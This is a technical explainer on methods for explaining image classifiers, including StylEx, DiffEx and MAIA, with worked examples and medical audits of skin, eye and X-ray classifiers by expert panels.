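StyleGAN2 learns to draw what its training pictures have in common, and it may leave out small details that a particular classifier depends on. StylEx, the method introduced in *Explaining in Style*, therefore trains a version of StyleGAN2 for one classifier C. For each training photograph x:

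1. An encoder E turns the photograph into a list of numbers, E(x).
2. The classifier scores the photograph, and StylEx adds its output C(x) to the list.
3. The generator G converts the longer list into style coordinates and draws a reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
4. A discriminator judges whether the reconstruction looks real, and the classifier scores it.

The encoder makes it possible to edit real photographs as well as generated images. The generator also receives the classifier's output, so every style coordinate depends partly on that output. This encourages the coordinates to represent features that affect the classifier.

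Training minimises the sum of four terms:

loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv, the adversarial term, penalises pictures that the discriminator recognises as generated. L_reg is a standard part of StyleGAN2 that encourages steps of equal size in the latent numbers to change the picture by similar amounts. L_rec keeps the reconstruction close to the original:

L_rec = |x′ − x| + LPIPS(x, x′) + |E(x′) − E(x)|

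These three parts compare the pixels, the appearance (LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person) and the encoder's lists. L_cls is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for x′ and x, as in Progressive Exaggeration.

The classifier term, L_cls, matters most for fine detail. Suppose a sign of disease covers 10 × 10 pixels of a 256 × 256 pixel picture, or 0.15%. Leaving it out barely changes the pixel comparison. But if the omission lowers the "diseased" score from 0.9 to 0.1, L_cls rises from 0 to 1.76, so training pushes the generator to draw the sign. Training with L_cls requires the classifier's gradient. As in other gradient-based edits, a pattern too faint to see could also reduce L_cls.

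### AttFind

Once the generator is ready, a search called AttFind needs only scores from the classifier. It takes a threshold t, a maximum number of features M, and a set of pictures that the classifier doesn't assign to class y.

1. For every picture, move each coordinate up and then down, and record how much each move changes the raw score for y.
2. Average these changes over the pictures, separately for each coordinate and direction.
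3. If moving a coordinate up and moving it down both raise the score on average, set both averages to zero.
4. Add the coordinate and direction with the largest average to the list.
5. Remove every picture in which this move raised the score by more than t, because the move already explains that picture.
6. Return to step 2 with the remaining pictures and coordinates, and stop when the list has M entries or no pictures are left.

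The following table shows invented changes in the log-odds of "boat" for four pictures that a classifier doesn't label as boats. Each cell gives the change from moving the coordinate up, followed by the change from moving it down.

| Picture | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| B | 3 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 2 / 2 |
| C | 1 / 0 | 2 / −1 | 3 / 1 |
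| D | 0 / 0 | 3 / −2 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 1.75 / −0.5 | 1.5 / −1 | 2 / 1 |

Let t be 1.5. Coordinate 3 has the largest average, but it raises the score in both directions, so AttFind sets its averages to zero and picks "coordinate 1 up". This move explains pictures A and B. In C and D, "coordinate 2 up" has an average of 2.5, so AttFind picks it next. This move explains both pictures, and the search stops. A person then looks at the edits and sees, say, that coordinate 1 adds water and coordinate 2 adds a hull.

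Removing explained pictures keeps variations of one feature from filling the list. Suppose a fourth coordinate adds reflections to the water and changes the four scores by 3, 3, 0.8 and 0. Its average change over all four pictures is 1.7, which would put it ahead of the hull. Over C and D, the average is only 0.4. But a feature that changes the scores of the same pictures as an earlier one may never make the list, even though the classifier uses it.

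The rule in step 3 can also discard features that the classifier uses. A coordinate that raises the score in both directions may only distort the picture, in which case it should be discarded. But the "bar" classifier described earlier responds to stripes that are either lighter or darker than their surroundings, so the rule would discard the stripe's brightness. The discarded coordinates are therefore worth inspecting.

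Step 1 takes about 1.8 million queries for 9,088 coordinates and 100 pictures, or roughly $4,400 at the price used earlier. Later rounds can reuse the same measurements. To explain a single photograph, StylEx can rank the listed features by their effect on that photograph, or combine them one at a time until the classifier's answer changes. For one leaf, three changes that each had a small effect flipped the answer when combined.

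### How StylEx performed

The StylEx researchers tested their method on seven pairs of datasets and classifiers. Two of the classifiers used photographs of animal faces, one to separate cats from dogs and the other to identify species of wild cat. Two used portraits, and predicted perceived gender and perceived age. The other three separated healthy from sick leaves, identified 200 species of bird, and detected diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina. Every classifier was at least 95% accurate.

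The first user study compared StylEx with a method from Wu and colleagues that picks the coordinates whose values differ most between pictures of the two classes. Participants watched two animations of one feature changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same feature. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With StylEx's top six coordinates, participants were right 96.0% of the time for gender (78.3% with the comparison method), 98.3% for age (85.0%), 93.3% for cats and dogs (65.0%) and 91.6% for leaves (91.0%).

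In the second study, other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. The same was true for fewer than half of the comparison method's coordinates.

The researchers also changed up to ten of the top features together in 1,000 pictures and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped. They repeated this with an ordinary generator, trained without the classifier.

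| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, AttFind | Ordinary generator, comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retina | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The methods in the last two columns use the same kind of generator and differ only in how they choose coordinates. Choosing by measured effect leaves out coordinates that only correlate with the answer, as sky does in the boat pictures.

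Training the generator without the classifier made almost no difference for faces but ruined the result for retinas, because the ordinary generator produced only healthy ones. Someone who can only query a face classifier could therefore run AttFind on an existing face generator and lose little. For cats and dogs, ten features were far too few, and it took 40 to flip 94% of the classifier's answers. The researchers attributed this to how different the two animals look.

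Lang and Mosseri (2022) stress in their blog post *Introducing StylEx* that the method explains the classifier, not reality. Google released trained generators but not the code for training new ones. Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found the method hard to reproduce because it takes a lot of computing time and the published information was incomplete. Another replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, had to rebuild the training code from scratch.

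### Splitting used from unused

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, build the separation into training without a later search. They train a variational autoencoder with two groups of coordinates, α and β. The α coordinates should affect the classifier's answer Y, while the β coordinates only help to draw realistic pictures. Training looks for the generator that maximises:

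I(α; Y) + λ × (similarity between generated and real pictures)

Here I(α; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much the α coordinates reveal about the classifier's answer:

I(α; Y) = average of ln( p(α, Y) / ( p(α) p(Y) ) )

Mutual information normally measures only association, but here it measures cause and effect, because the method draws each coordinate independently and so nothing else can link α to the classifier's answer. The method needs class probabilities and gradients, but no labelled features.

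O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used one α coordinate and seven β coordinates for a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. Changing α turned one digit into the other, while changing the β coordinates altered properties such as slant and thickness without changing the classifier's answer. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, replacing an α coordinate with a random value sharply reduced accuracy, but replacing a β coordinate barely affected it.

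This separates what the classifier uses from what it ignores, but may not separate the used features from one another. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues proved that for a classifier based on a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, the best single α coordinate points in the direction of the weights. For the boat classifier, such a coordinate would mix one part hull with three parts water. Using more α coordinates doesn't necessarily help. When a classifier required two conditions at once, both coordinates moved towards the same mixture if λ was small, while a larger λ separated them.

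### Directions that work on many pictures

The query-only method in *Global Counterfactual Directions* looks for its directions in a diffusion autoencoder, which stores most of a picture's content in a short code, typically of 512 numbers, and the fine details in a separate noise pattern. The search has four steps:

1. Make many small random changes to the code of one picture, draw the results and have the classifier score them.
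2. Train a small network to predict, from the code, both the score and how different the picture looks from the original.
3. Use this network's gradient to find the direction that changes the score most for the least visible change. Its second derivatives supply further directions at right angles to each other.
4. For each new picture, try several distances along a direction and keep the best.

A direction found from one portrait flipped the classifier's answer in 97.5% of portraits for smiling and 96.0% for age. For five findings on chest X-rays, the rates ranged from 74.7% to 91.4%. Starting from five different portraits gave an average flip rate of 96.4% for age, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the choice of portrait hardly affected the rate.

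It does affect what changes in the picture, however. A single age direction changed the skin and mouth of one woman but the upper lip of two men, perhaps because older men in the data more often have moustaches. The directions therefore have a global effect on the score, but they aren't single features. Directions at right angles to each other in the code don't necessarily change separate features either, since several of the smile directions changed both the mouth and cheeks, each in a different way.

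### Starting from a list of words

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, in *Explaining in Diffusion*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, avoid the problem of naming coordinates by starting with names. Their method, DiffEx, shows a few pictures to a vision-language model, a model that handles both images and text, and asks for a list of features arranged from broad to specific. "Beard", for instance, leads to "goatee" and "full beard". An existing text-guided diffusion editor then adds each feature to N sample pictures, and DiffEx calculates its influence:

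influence(s) = | average score with feature s added − average score of the originals |

To avoid testing everything, DiffEx scores the broad groups first and keeps only the few with the most influence. It then adds more specific features from those groups, keeping each new combination only if it has more influence than the one it extends. This can miss an influential feature in a group that looks unimportant overall. The absolute difference doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, so the signed difference is worth recording too.

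DiffEx found that a collar made a classifier more likely to label an image "dog". It also works on whole scenes, where a tractor or a dirt road made a classifier rate a place as more rural. Some features mattered mainly in combination. Lip colour and eye makeup each had little effect on the age a classifier assigned to a face, but together they made it rate the face as much younger.

Some of the features in the 2024 version, *Explaining in Diffusion*, are uninformative. It ranks "glaucoma" first for a classifier of retinal disease and includes "leaf disease" among the top five for sick leaves. Such features mostly restate the class and don't identify which visible property matters.

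The user studies support the method less than they seem to. In one, 35 people chose which feature had changed in pictures of birds. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM, a method that makes saliency maps. But only the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the feature. In the other study, 50 people rated how well the edits changed only the intended feature. The average rating was 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces, so the measured influence of a feature may include the effects of other changes.

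### Reusing an existing image model

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) takes its coordinates from an existing image model, such as CLIP, which it leaves unchanged. It trains a diffusion model to reconstruct a picture from z, the list of numbers CLIP produces for that picture. To find separate directions without labels, it uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most. If labels for known features exist, it uses orthogonal Procrustes to rotate the coordinates to match them.

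To explain a classifier, they first imitate it with a weighted sum w · z, called a linear probe, whose sign gives the answer. Moving z by the following amount along a direction v exactly reverses the probe's score:

change = −2 × ( w · z ) / ( w · v ) × v

Suppose the score is −2, and the weights are 3 along a water direction and 1 along a hull direction. Reaching +2 takes a step of 4/3 along the water direction or 4 along the hull direction. A shorter step means the probe relies more on that direction. A very long step may produce a list of numbers that the diffusion model can't turn into a proper image.

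The method is much faster than SCE but less reliable. For a classifier of blond hair, it made about 12 edits per second, while SCE made 0.02. Only 42% of its edits flipped the answers of both the classifier and a newly trained copy, compared with 92% for SCE and 20% for DiME. The probe may also fail to imitate the classifier if CLIP's numbers leave out something the classifier uses. Comparing the two on new pictures would reveal such a failure.

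### What each method requires

| Method | Training | Access to the classifier | Features known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StylEx | A new generator for each classifier | Gradients for training, scores for the search | No |
| Generative causal explanations | A new, usually small generator for each classifier | Class probabilities and gradients | No |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | An autoencoder for each kind of image and a small network for each classifier | Scores | No |
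| DiffEx | None | Scores | Yes, from a language model's list |
| Disentangled diffusion autoencoder | A diffusion model for each kind of image and a linear probe for each classifier | Scores | Only for the version that uses labels |

DiffEx is the easiest to start with for everyday pictures and query-only access. It can't find a feature that is missing from its list, so it is a poor choice when the suspected feature has no familiar name. StylEx suits that case better if gradients are available and the budget allows training a GAN.

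### When coordinates and features don't match

A coordinate may mix several features. If one coordinate adds both water and sky, AttFind reports an effect of 0.612 for it, and a person may name it "sky". In pictures of a small square, Bender and Morik found that two of their unlabelled directions both moved the square diagonally, instead of one moving it sideways and the other up and down. Mixing is easiest to notice when several people independently describe the same edits, using many different pictures. If their descriptions disagree, or agree only for some kinds of picture, the coordinate needs splitting. But if water and sky change together in every picture, people may all name only the more obvious one.

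Sometimes the generator never learned the feature, as with the ordinary generator that drew only healthy retinas, so the feature is missing from the list. One check is to encode real pictures, redraw them without edits and compare the classifier's scores before and after. A large difference means the generator has lost or altered something the classifier uses. Matching scores are weaker evidence that nothing was lost with StylEx, because its generator receives the original score and could replace the sign that was in the picture with a typical sign of the class.

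A feature may also be spread over several coordinates. Suppose three coordinates each add a third of the water and raise the log-odds of "boat" by 1. For a boat on a trailer, moving one of them raises the score from 0.269 to 0.500, while moving all three raises it to 0.881. Each coordinate appears to matter only as much as the hull, although the water as a whole matters three times as much. With a threshold of 1.5, AttFind would not count any of the three coordinates as explaining any picture. Bender and Morik note that large image models often store the same information in several directions. Entries with similar descriptions may therefore be parts of one feature, and moving their coordinates together gives the effect of the whole feature.

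## Having experts name the features

Someone still has to say what changed in an edited image, and their training limits what they can say. A layperson comparing two versions of a mole might report that one is darker. A dermatologist might add that the net of brown lines inside the mole has become irregular, a recognised sign of melanoma. Two audits of medical classifiers turned such observations into findings in very different ways.

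### Five skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai et al., 2023) audits five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless look-alikes such as moles. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) were smartphone apps. The researchers extracted the apps' networks from the Android installation files, which gave them gradient access that ordinary users don't have.

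They used 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 clinical photographs, taken with ordinary cameras. For each classifier and each collection, they trained a separate generator with a modified version of Progressive Exaggeration. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. The rest of the procedure had six steps:

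1. Make two edits of each photograph, one aimed at a "malignant" score of 0.05 and the other at 0.95.
2. Discard the pair unless the two edits fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold.
3. Have two dermatologists look for visual flaws, such as droplet-shaped blotches, and discard any image that either of them rejects.
4. Keep a photograph only if its edits pass for all five classifiers.
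5. Shuffle the pairs from all the classifiers, and show the two edits in random order.
6. Ask each dermatologist separately which edit looks more like a melanoma, which features differ, and which edit shows more of each feature.

The final set had 92 clinical and 100 dermoscopic photographs, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The dermatologists needed about half an hour for 20 pairs, so the whole set would take each of them about 24 hours. They set aside 4% of the images as too flawed to assess. Both were authors of the study, so it was important that the shuffling kept them from knowing which classifier a pair came from or which edit it classified as malignant.

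Step 4 ensures that differences between classifiers don't come from using different photographs, but it is strict. If 60% of the edits passed for each classifier, independently of the others, only 8% of the photographs would pass for all five. A feature that one generator draws badly could be lost here, so the rejected edits are worth checking too.

### Why the edits come in opposing pairs

Suppose a generator slightly smooths the skin in every picture it redraws. Someone comparing the original photograph with the malignant edit would list smooth skin as a sign of malignancy. In an opposing pair, both edits have smoother skin, so the smoothing doesn't appear as a difference.

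Pairs don't help when the generator makes an irrelevant change in only one direction. The original version of Progressive Exaggeration encourages this because its discriminator checks whether an edit looks like real photographs with the requested score. If those photographs often contain a ruler, the generator may learn to add one. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to check only whether the edit looks like a real photograph.

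To test the change, they trained a classifier on skin images, then trained both versions of the generator on copies of those images with a red dot added to the corner of every melanoma image. The classifier had never seen the dot, so it was unlikely to use the dot to classify images. The original version of the generator altered the dot, but the new version did not. This suggests the change works, although a dot in the corner is easier to leave unaltered than a feature such as skin colour, which overlaps with everything else in the picture.

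### From notes to a score

For the first 100 pairs, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped similar descriptions, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a list. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists chose from this list but could still add new features. The final lists had 45 entries for dermoscopic images and more than 60 for clinical ones.

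For each classifier, feature and direction, the score is:

score = number of notes / (number of pairs × number of experts)

For example, if one dermatologist notes darker pigment in the malignant edit of 60 out of 100 pairs and the other does so in 40, the score is 0.5. The researchers assigned a feature to the malignant side if its score there was more than twice its score on the benign side, and vice versa. Otherwise they recorded no main direction.

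| Feature | Where it appeared | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Malignant edits, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant edits | Accepted sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant dermoscopic edits for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Accepted sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Possible sign of sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
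| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign dermoscopic edits, sometimes malignant clinical ones | Not an accepted sign |
| Net-like texture of surrounding skin | Benign edits for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an accepted sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Benign edits for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | Probably lighting or colour balance |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant clinical edits | Could be skin tone, lighting or shadow |

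Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent feature for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers differed more in how they used the surrounding skin. In one case, Scanoma mistook a harmless lesion for a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked a net-like texture. Another of its false alarms was a dark lesion with an irregular pigment network, which the dermatologists said they would have biopsied too.

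The researchers had first tried three kinds of saliency map on the same classifiers. The maps revealed little except that the classifiers may focus on the lesion, where pigment, redness and texture overlap.

### What agreement means

In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature differed and in which direction, but they disagreed on how often it differed. An audit with one annotator would therefore probably have found similar directions but different frequencies.

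The researchers also compared each dermatologist with each classifier on which edit looked more like a melanoma, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance agreement is 50%, agreeing on 80% of pairs gives a κ of 0.6. ModelDerm had a negative κ on dermoscopic images, so it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance. Its developers had trained it only on clinical photographs, and on dermoscopic ones it tended to treat darker pigment as benign. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but other classifiers detected melanomas more accurately, so closer agreement with experts about what looks dangerous doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes.

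Agreement on a description also doesn't settle its cause. In the 2023 version of the audit, DeGrave and colleagues took the darker surrounding skin as evidence of how classifiers come to be biased against dark skin. They were more cautious in the 2024 version. They had tried to separate skin tone from lighting by changing the brightness of the photographs in three ways, and the results depended on the method.

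### Eight tasks and a mixed panel

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) applied StylEx to eight tasks, three with photographs of the front of the eye, three with photographs of the retina, and two with chest X-rays. Unlike the edits of skin lesions, each StylEx edit changes only one coordinate, so the experts see one candidate feature at a time.

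An automated search much like AttFind ranked the coordinates by the share of images in which moving a coordinate by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation changed the classifier's score by more than 0.15. A panel then viewed the coordinates with the largest shares.

An ophthalmologist first described what each coordinate changed in the eye images, and a radiologist did the same for the X-rays. Machine learning engineers and social scientists then joined the specialist to discuss why the change might help the classifier. The panel had to know the task to discuss this, so its members weren't blinded as the dermatologists were. They also worked towards a consensus instead of giving independent answers.

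| Task | What the edit changed as the score rose | The panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spoke-shaped cloudiness in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoking | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower small arteries in the retina | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter vessels over the white of the eye | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounder |
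| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid edges | Possible sign of gland disease, worth studying |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left side of the heart | Known sign |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Different exposure | Probable confounder |

The known signs served as positive controls. If StylEx had missed the spokes in a cataract, there would be little reason to trust it on a task that doctors can't perform, such as judging blood sugar from a photograph of the eye.

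The eyeliner finding shows why a panel needs more than medical knowledge. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner edit also raised the classifier's score for "female". The panel concluded that the classifier may be using makeup as a clue to sex and age. Developers would need to deal with this before using the classifier, because it could miss low haemoglobin in people who don't wear eyeliner.

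The panel linked exposure to the way hospitals take X-rays. Patients too ill to stand are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and these images vary more in exposure. But the direction of the effect is unclear. In the study's summary, the classifier treated underexposed images as abnormal, while in its results section these images are described as darker and overexposed. An investigator should describe what is visible ("the image is darker") before adding a technical explanation, which makes such contradictions easier to catch.

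The experts couldn't clearly describe or explain some of the changes they saw in the animations. An audit should report how many of these there were, because leaving them out would make the classifier seem easier to understand than it is.

### Why the findings are hypotheses

Lang and colleagues present their explanations as hypotheses, and their result linking eyeliner to low haemoglobin shows why. Editing a picture and watching the score can show that the classifier responds to the edit. Calling the edit "eyeliner" is an interpretation, because the edit might also have darkened the eyelashes. Editing pictures also can't explain why eyeliner goes with low haemoglobin among the people in the dataset. To explain that, someone would have to compare people who are otherwise alike and establish whether the eyeliner or the low haemoglobin came first, and the study wasn't designed to do either.

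A panel can find a plausible explanation for almost any result. In X-rays, a higher collarbone lowered the classifier's score for "Black". The panel had expected the opposite, because it associated high collarbones with portable X-rays and thought these would be more common among Black patients, who are in hospital more often. It then suggested that this dataset had an unusual mix of patients, which may be true but is untested. Asking panel members to write down the direction they expect before they see the result would show how often they find an explanation only afterwards.

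The panel included social scientists partly to keep social differences from being mistaken for biological ones. For instance, more visible bones raised the classifier's score for "Black", which denser bones could explain. The panel refused to conclude that the cause was biological, because nutrition, environment and other unmeasured factors also affect bone density.

### How often is not how much

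DeGrave and colleagues warn that how often experts note a feature depends on more than the classifier's response to it, so ranking features by this frequency can mislead. A feature may apply to only a few photographs, it may be hard for the generator to draw, or the experts may overlook it. For example, the study's generators may rarely have changed the size of a lesion, because similar networks are poor at making large changes of shape.

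Suppose a ruler appears in 3% of photographs and adds 0.6 to the "malignant" score in each. Slightly redder skin adds 0.02, but the generator changes the redness in 60% of the pairs. The dermatologists would note redness twenty times as often as rulers, although a ruler has thirty times the effect where it appears.

DeGrave and colleagues could measure the effect of colour directly, because a program can shift an image's colour without redrawing anything. When they did this to all 20,260 dermoscopic images, a pinker tint lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. But the notes didn't measure the size of the effect. The dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, yet the largest average change from any colour shift was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score.

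The problem remains when a computer does the counting. With a threshold of 0.15, a coordinate that raises every score by 0.14 gets a share of 0%. A coordinate that raises a fifth of the scores by 0.16 and doesn't change the rest gets 20%, although its average effect is only 0.032. The computer has already measured both the share and the average change, so they are easy to report together.

### How many images and how many experts

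An audit needs more pairs to find rarer features. If a feature changes in a share p of pairs, the chance that it changes in none of n pairs is (1 − p)^n. With 100 pairs, an audit has a 5% chance of missing a feature that changes in 3% of pairs and a 37% chance of missing one that changes in 1%.

Experts also overlook things. If a dermatologist notices the 3% feature only half the time it appears, the chance of missing it in 100 pairs rises to 22%. Adding a second, equally attentive dermatologist who overlooks different cases lowers it to 10%, so it helps to have two people look at the same pairs while the list of features is still growing. If they agree, they could save time by splitting the remaining pairs.

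A feature's direction is also reliable only if an expert notes the feature enough times. If a feature is equally likely to appear in either edit and one expert notes it four times, it has a 62.5% chance of passing the "more than twice as often" rule. With 40 notes, the chance falls to about 4%. The rule works well for common features such as darker pigment, but rare ones need a larger sample or a stricter test.

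A single expert can be enough for a quick check. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), an ophthalmologist reviewed 19 features that researchers had found inside a model of retinal images. Each feature had its own page showing the six images in which it was strongest, and the pages came in random order under neutral codes. She described what the images on each page had in common, marked where it appeared, rated her confidence, and judged 13 of the features clinically meaningful. A program had independently flagged four of the other six as signs of image borders or poor image quality. These features came from inside the model, but the same kind of page would suit edited images. With only one reviewer, though, nobody can tell how many of her judgements a colleague would share.

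### Free description or a fixed list

Free description can uncover features that nobody expected, such as eyeliner, but people may use different words for the same feature. A fixed list is faster and makes counting easy, but it directs experts' attention to the features already on it. DeGrave and colleagues' combination of the two is a sensible default, but it can miss rare features. Their first 100 pairs came from a mixture of five classifiers, so each classifier contributed only about 20. A feature that changes in 5% of one classifier's pairs has a 36% chance of changing in none of those 20. Experts can add features later, but this helps only if they keep looking for new ones.

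The level of detail in the list also affects the ranking. The clinical list had separate entries for skin texture, skin grooves and wrinkles. If the experts note each in a different 10% of pairs, all three rank low, but a single entry covering all three would score 30%. Investigators can check for this by merging related entries and seeing whether the order changes.

### Screening against real images

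When experts are asked to reject unrealistic edits, the images they rate need to include some real ones. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists each rated 40 edited mammograms from a set of 100, so every image received two or three ratings. Real and edited mammograms both often scored only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism. Without ratings of the real ones, the researchers might have blamed the generator for flaws that were already in the source images.

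An edit can also look realistic and still change too much. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) warns that small edits to cross-sectional scans of the retina can alter subtle features that identify a person, such as the thickness of the retina's layers. The two images in a pair could then look like they come from different patients, and an expert might list differences that have nothing to do with the disease. The paper recommends measuring these changes directly, for example by using separate classifiers to check whether an edit has changed the patient's apparent sex or which eye the scan shows.

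### One black box explaining another

Both audits depend on generators, which are as hard to inspect as the classifiers. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that this makes it difficult to tell whether a change comes from the classifier or the generator. Their alternative uses no generator:

1. For each image classified as diseased, hide parts of it to find a small set of pixels that is enough for that answer.
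2. Take an image classified as healthy, find the most similar diseased one, and collect the values of its important pixels.
3. Move the pixels inside a small rectangle of the healthy image towards those values, a step at a time, until the classifier answers "diseased". If this fails, use a larger rectangle.

This method needs only the classifier's outputs and a collection of images it classifies as diseased. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The method changed the classifiers' outputs with smaller edits than the generator-based methods they compared it with.

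Kelly and colleagues consider it acceptable for an audit to use edits that don't look like real disease. Such edits make the experts' task harder, because a dermatologist may have no name for a rectangle of slightly altered brightness. The method is more useful for checking a feature that already has a name. If experts report that darker pigment matters, an investigator can edit only the lesion and see whether changing its pixel values is enough to change the classifier's answer.

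## Having language models propose and test features

Experts take a long time to describe edited photographs, but programs that describe pictures can do a rougher version of this work in seconds. The simplest ones describe the pictures that a classifier got wrong or scored highly. More ambitious ones use a language model to guess which features matter, create pictures to test the guess, and revise it.

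### Keywords from captions

Bias-to-text (B2T) is a method from Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. It takes labelled pictures of one class, sorts them by whether the classifier got them right, and then follows three steps:

1. A captioning model writes a short description of each misclassified picture.
2. A keyword program picks up to 20 words or short phrases from these descriptions.
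3. CLIP measures how much better each keyword fits the misclassified pictures than the others.

score(keyword) = average similarity to misclassified pictures − average similarity to correctly classified pictures

CLIP's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the published scores must be on a larger scale, probably multiplied by 100.

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy with the keyword | Accuracy for the whole class |
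|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond hair | actress | −1.28 | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Landbird | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% | 89.9% |
| Ant | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| Horizontal bar | swings | 7.01 | 6.3% | 70.8% |

A high score marks pictures that the classifier tends to get wrong. "Man" therefore suggests that this classifier associates blond hair with women.

B2T took about 30 minutes to caption 19,867 portraits on one graphics card, and its other steps took less than a minute. It needs only the predicted class from the classifier, but it also needs correct labels. Someone without labels could compare high-scoring with low-scoring pictures instead, or try *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025), which starts from a written description of the classifier's task.

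Captioning works poorly on specialised images. When Kim and colleagues tried chest X-rays, the captioning model produced phrases such as "broken nose". For satellite images it produced "city from the air", which is correct but not useful.

### Why keywords show only correlation

The invented boat classifier labels a picture "boat" only when it contains water, so every boat it misses is out of the water. As before, sky appears in 90% of pictures with water and 10% of pictures without it.

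| Feature | Correctly classified boats that have it | Misclassified boats that have it | True effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 100% | 0% | 0.612 |
| Sky | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Hull | 100% | 100% | 0.150 |

The classifier ignores sky, which separates the two groups almost as well as water does, and uses the hull, which doesn't separate them at all. The captions of the missed boats also can't show directly that the water is missing, so a person would have to infer it from mentions of a trailer or a driveway.

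Some keywords come from mistakes in the labels. "Bee" was a keyword for pictures labelled "fly" that the classifier had classified as bees, and some of these pictures did show bees. "Swings" is similarly ambiguous, because a playground may contain both a swing and a horizontal bar, and the classifier may have identified the one that wasn't labelled.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on matching pictures of waterbirds. But they used CLIP similarity both to calculate the score and to decide which pictures matched, so some of the correlation is automatic. For ants and horizontal bars, the classifier was a version of CLIP, so the scoring model may share the classifier's associations.

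To test whether flowers make the classifier mistake ants for bees, you have to change the flowers while keeping the ants. Ravuru and Srivastava combine the two stages for text. A language model reads small batches of training sentences without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a short expression that is true or false for any sentence, so a computer can count the pattern exactly. The rewriting test described earlier then shows which of the predictive patterns the classifier uses.

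### MAIA: an agent with tools

An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step and uses other programs to carry it out. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that studies image networks. It uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to write short Python programs that can find real pictures with high scores, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and run them through the network.

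MAIA was mainly used to describe single units inside networks, but it can also study a class score. The researchers gave it classes from ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, and asked it to find settings where the score was low or kinds of object that the classifier preferred. It found differences for some classes, but the scores for "flagpole" were similar across all the pictures it tested. The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory and say it revealed only broad kinds of failure.

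They also used MAIA to repair a dog-breed classifier that had learned to rely on backgrounds. MAIA tested 50 units in the last layer and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. Retraining the final step on these units raised accuracy on dogs with unfamiliar backgrounds from 73.1% to 83.7%. Retraining it on 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method raised accuracy to only 75.7%. This repair requires access to the network's internals.

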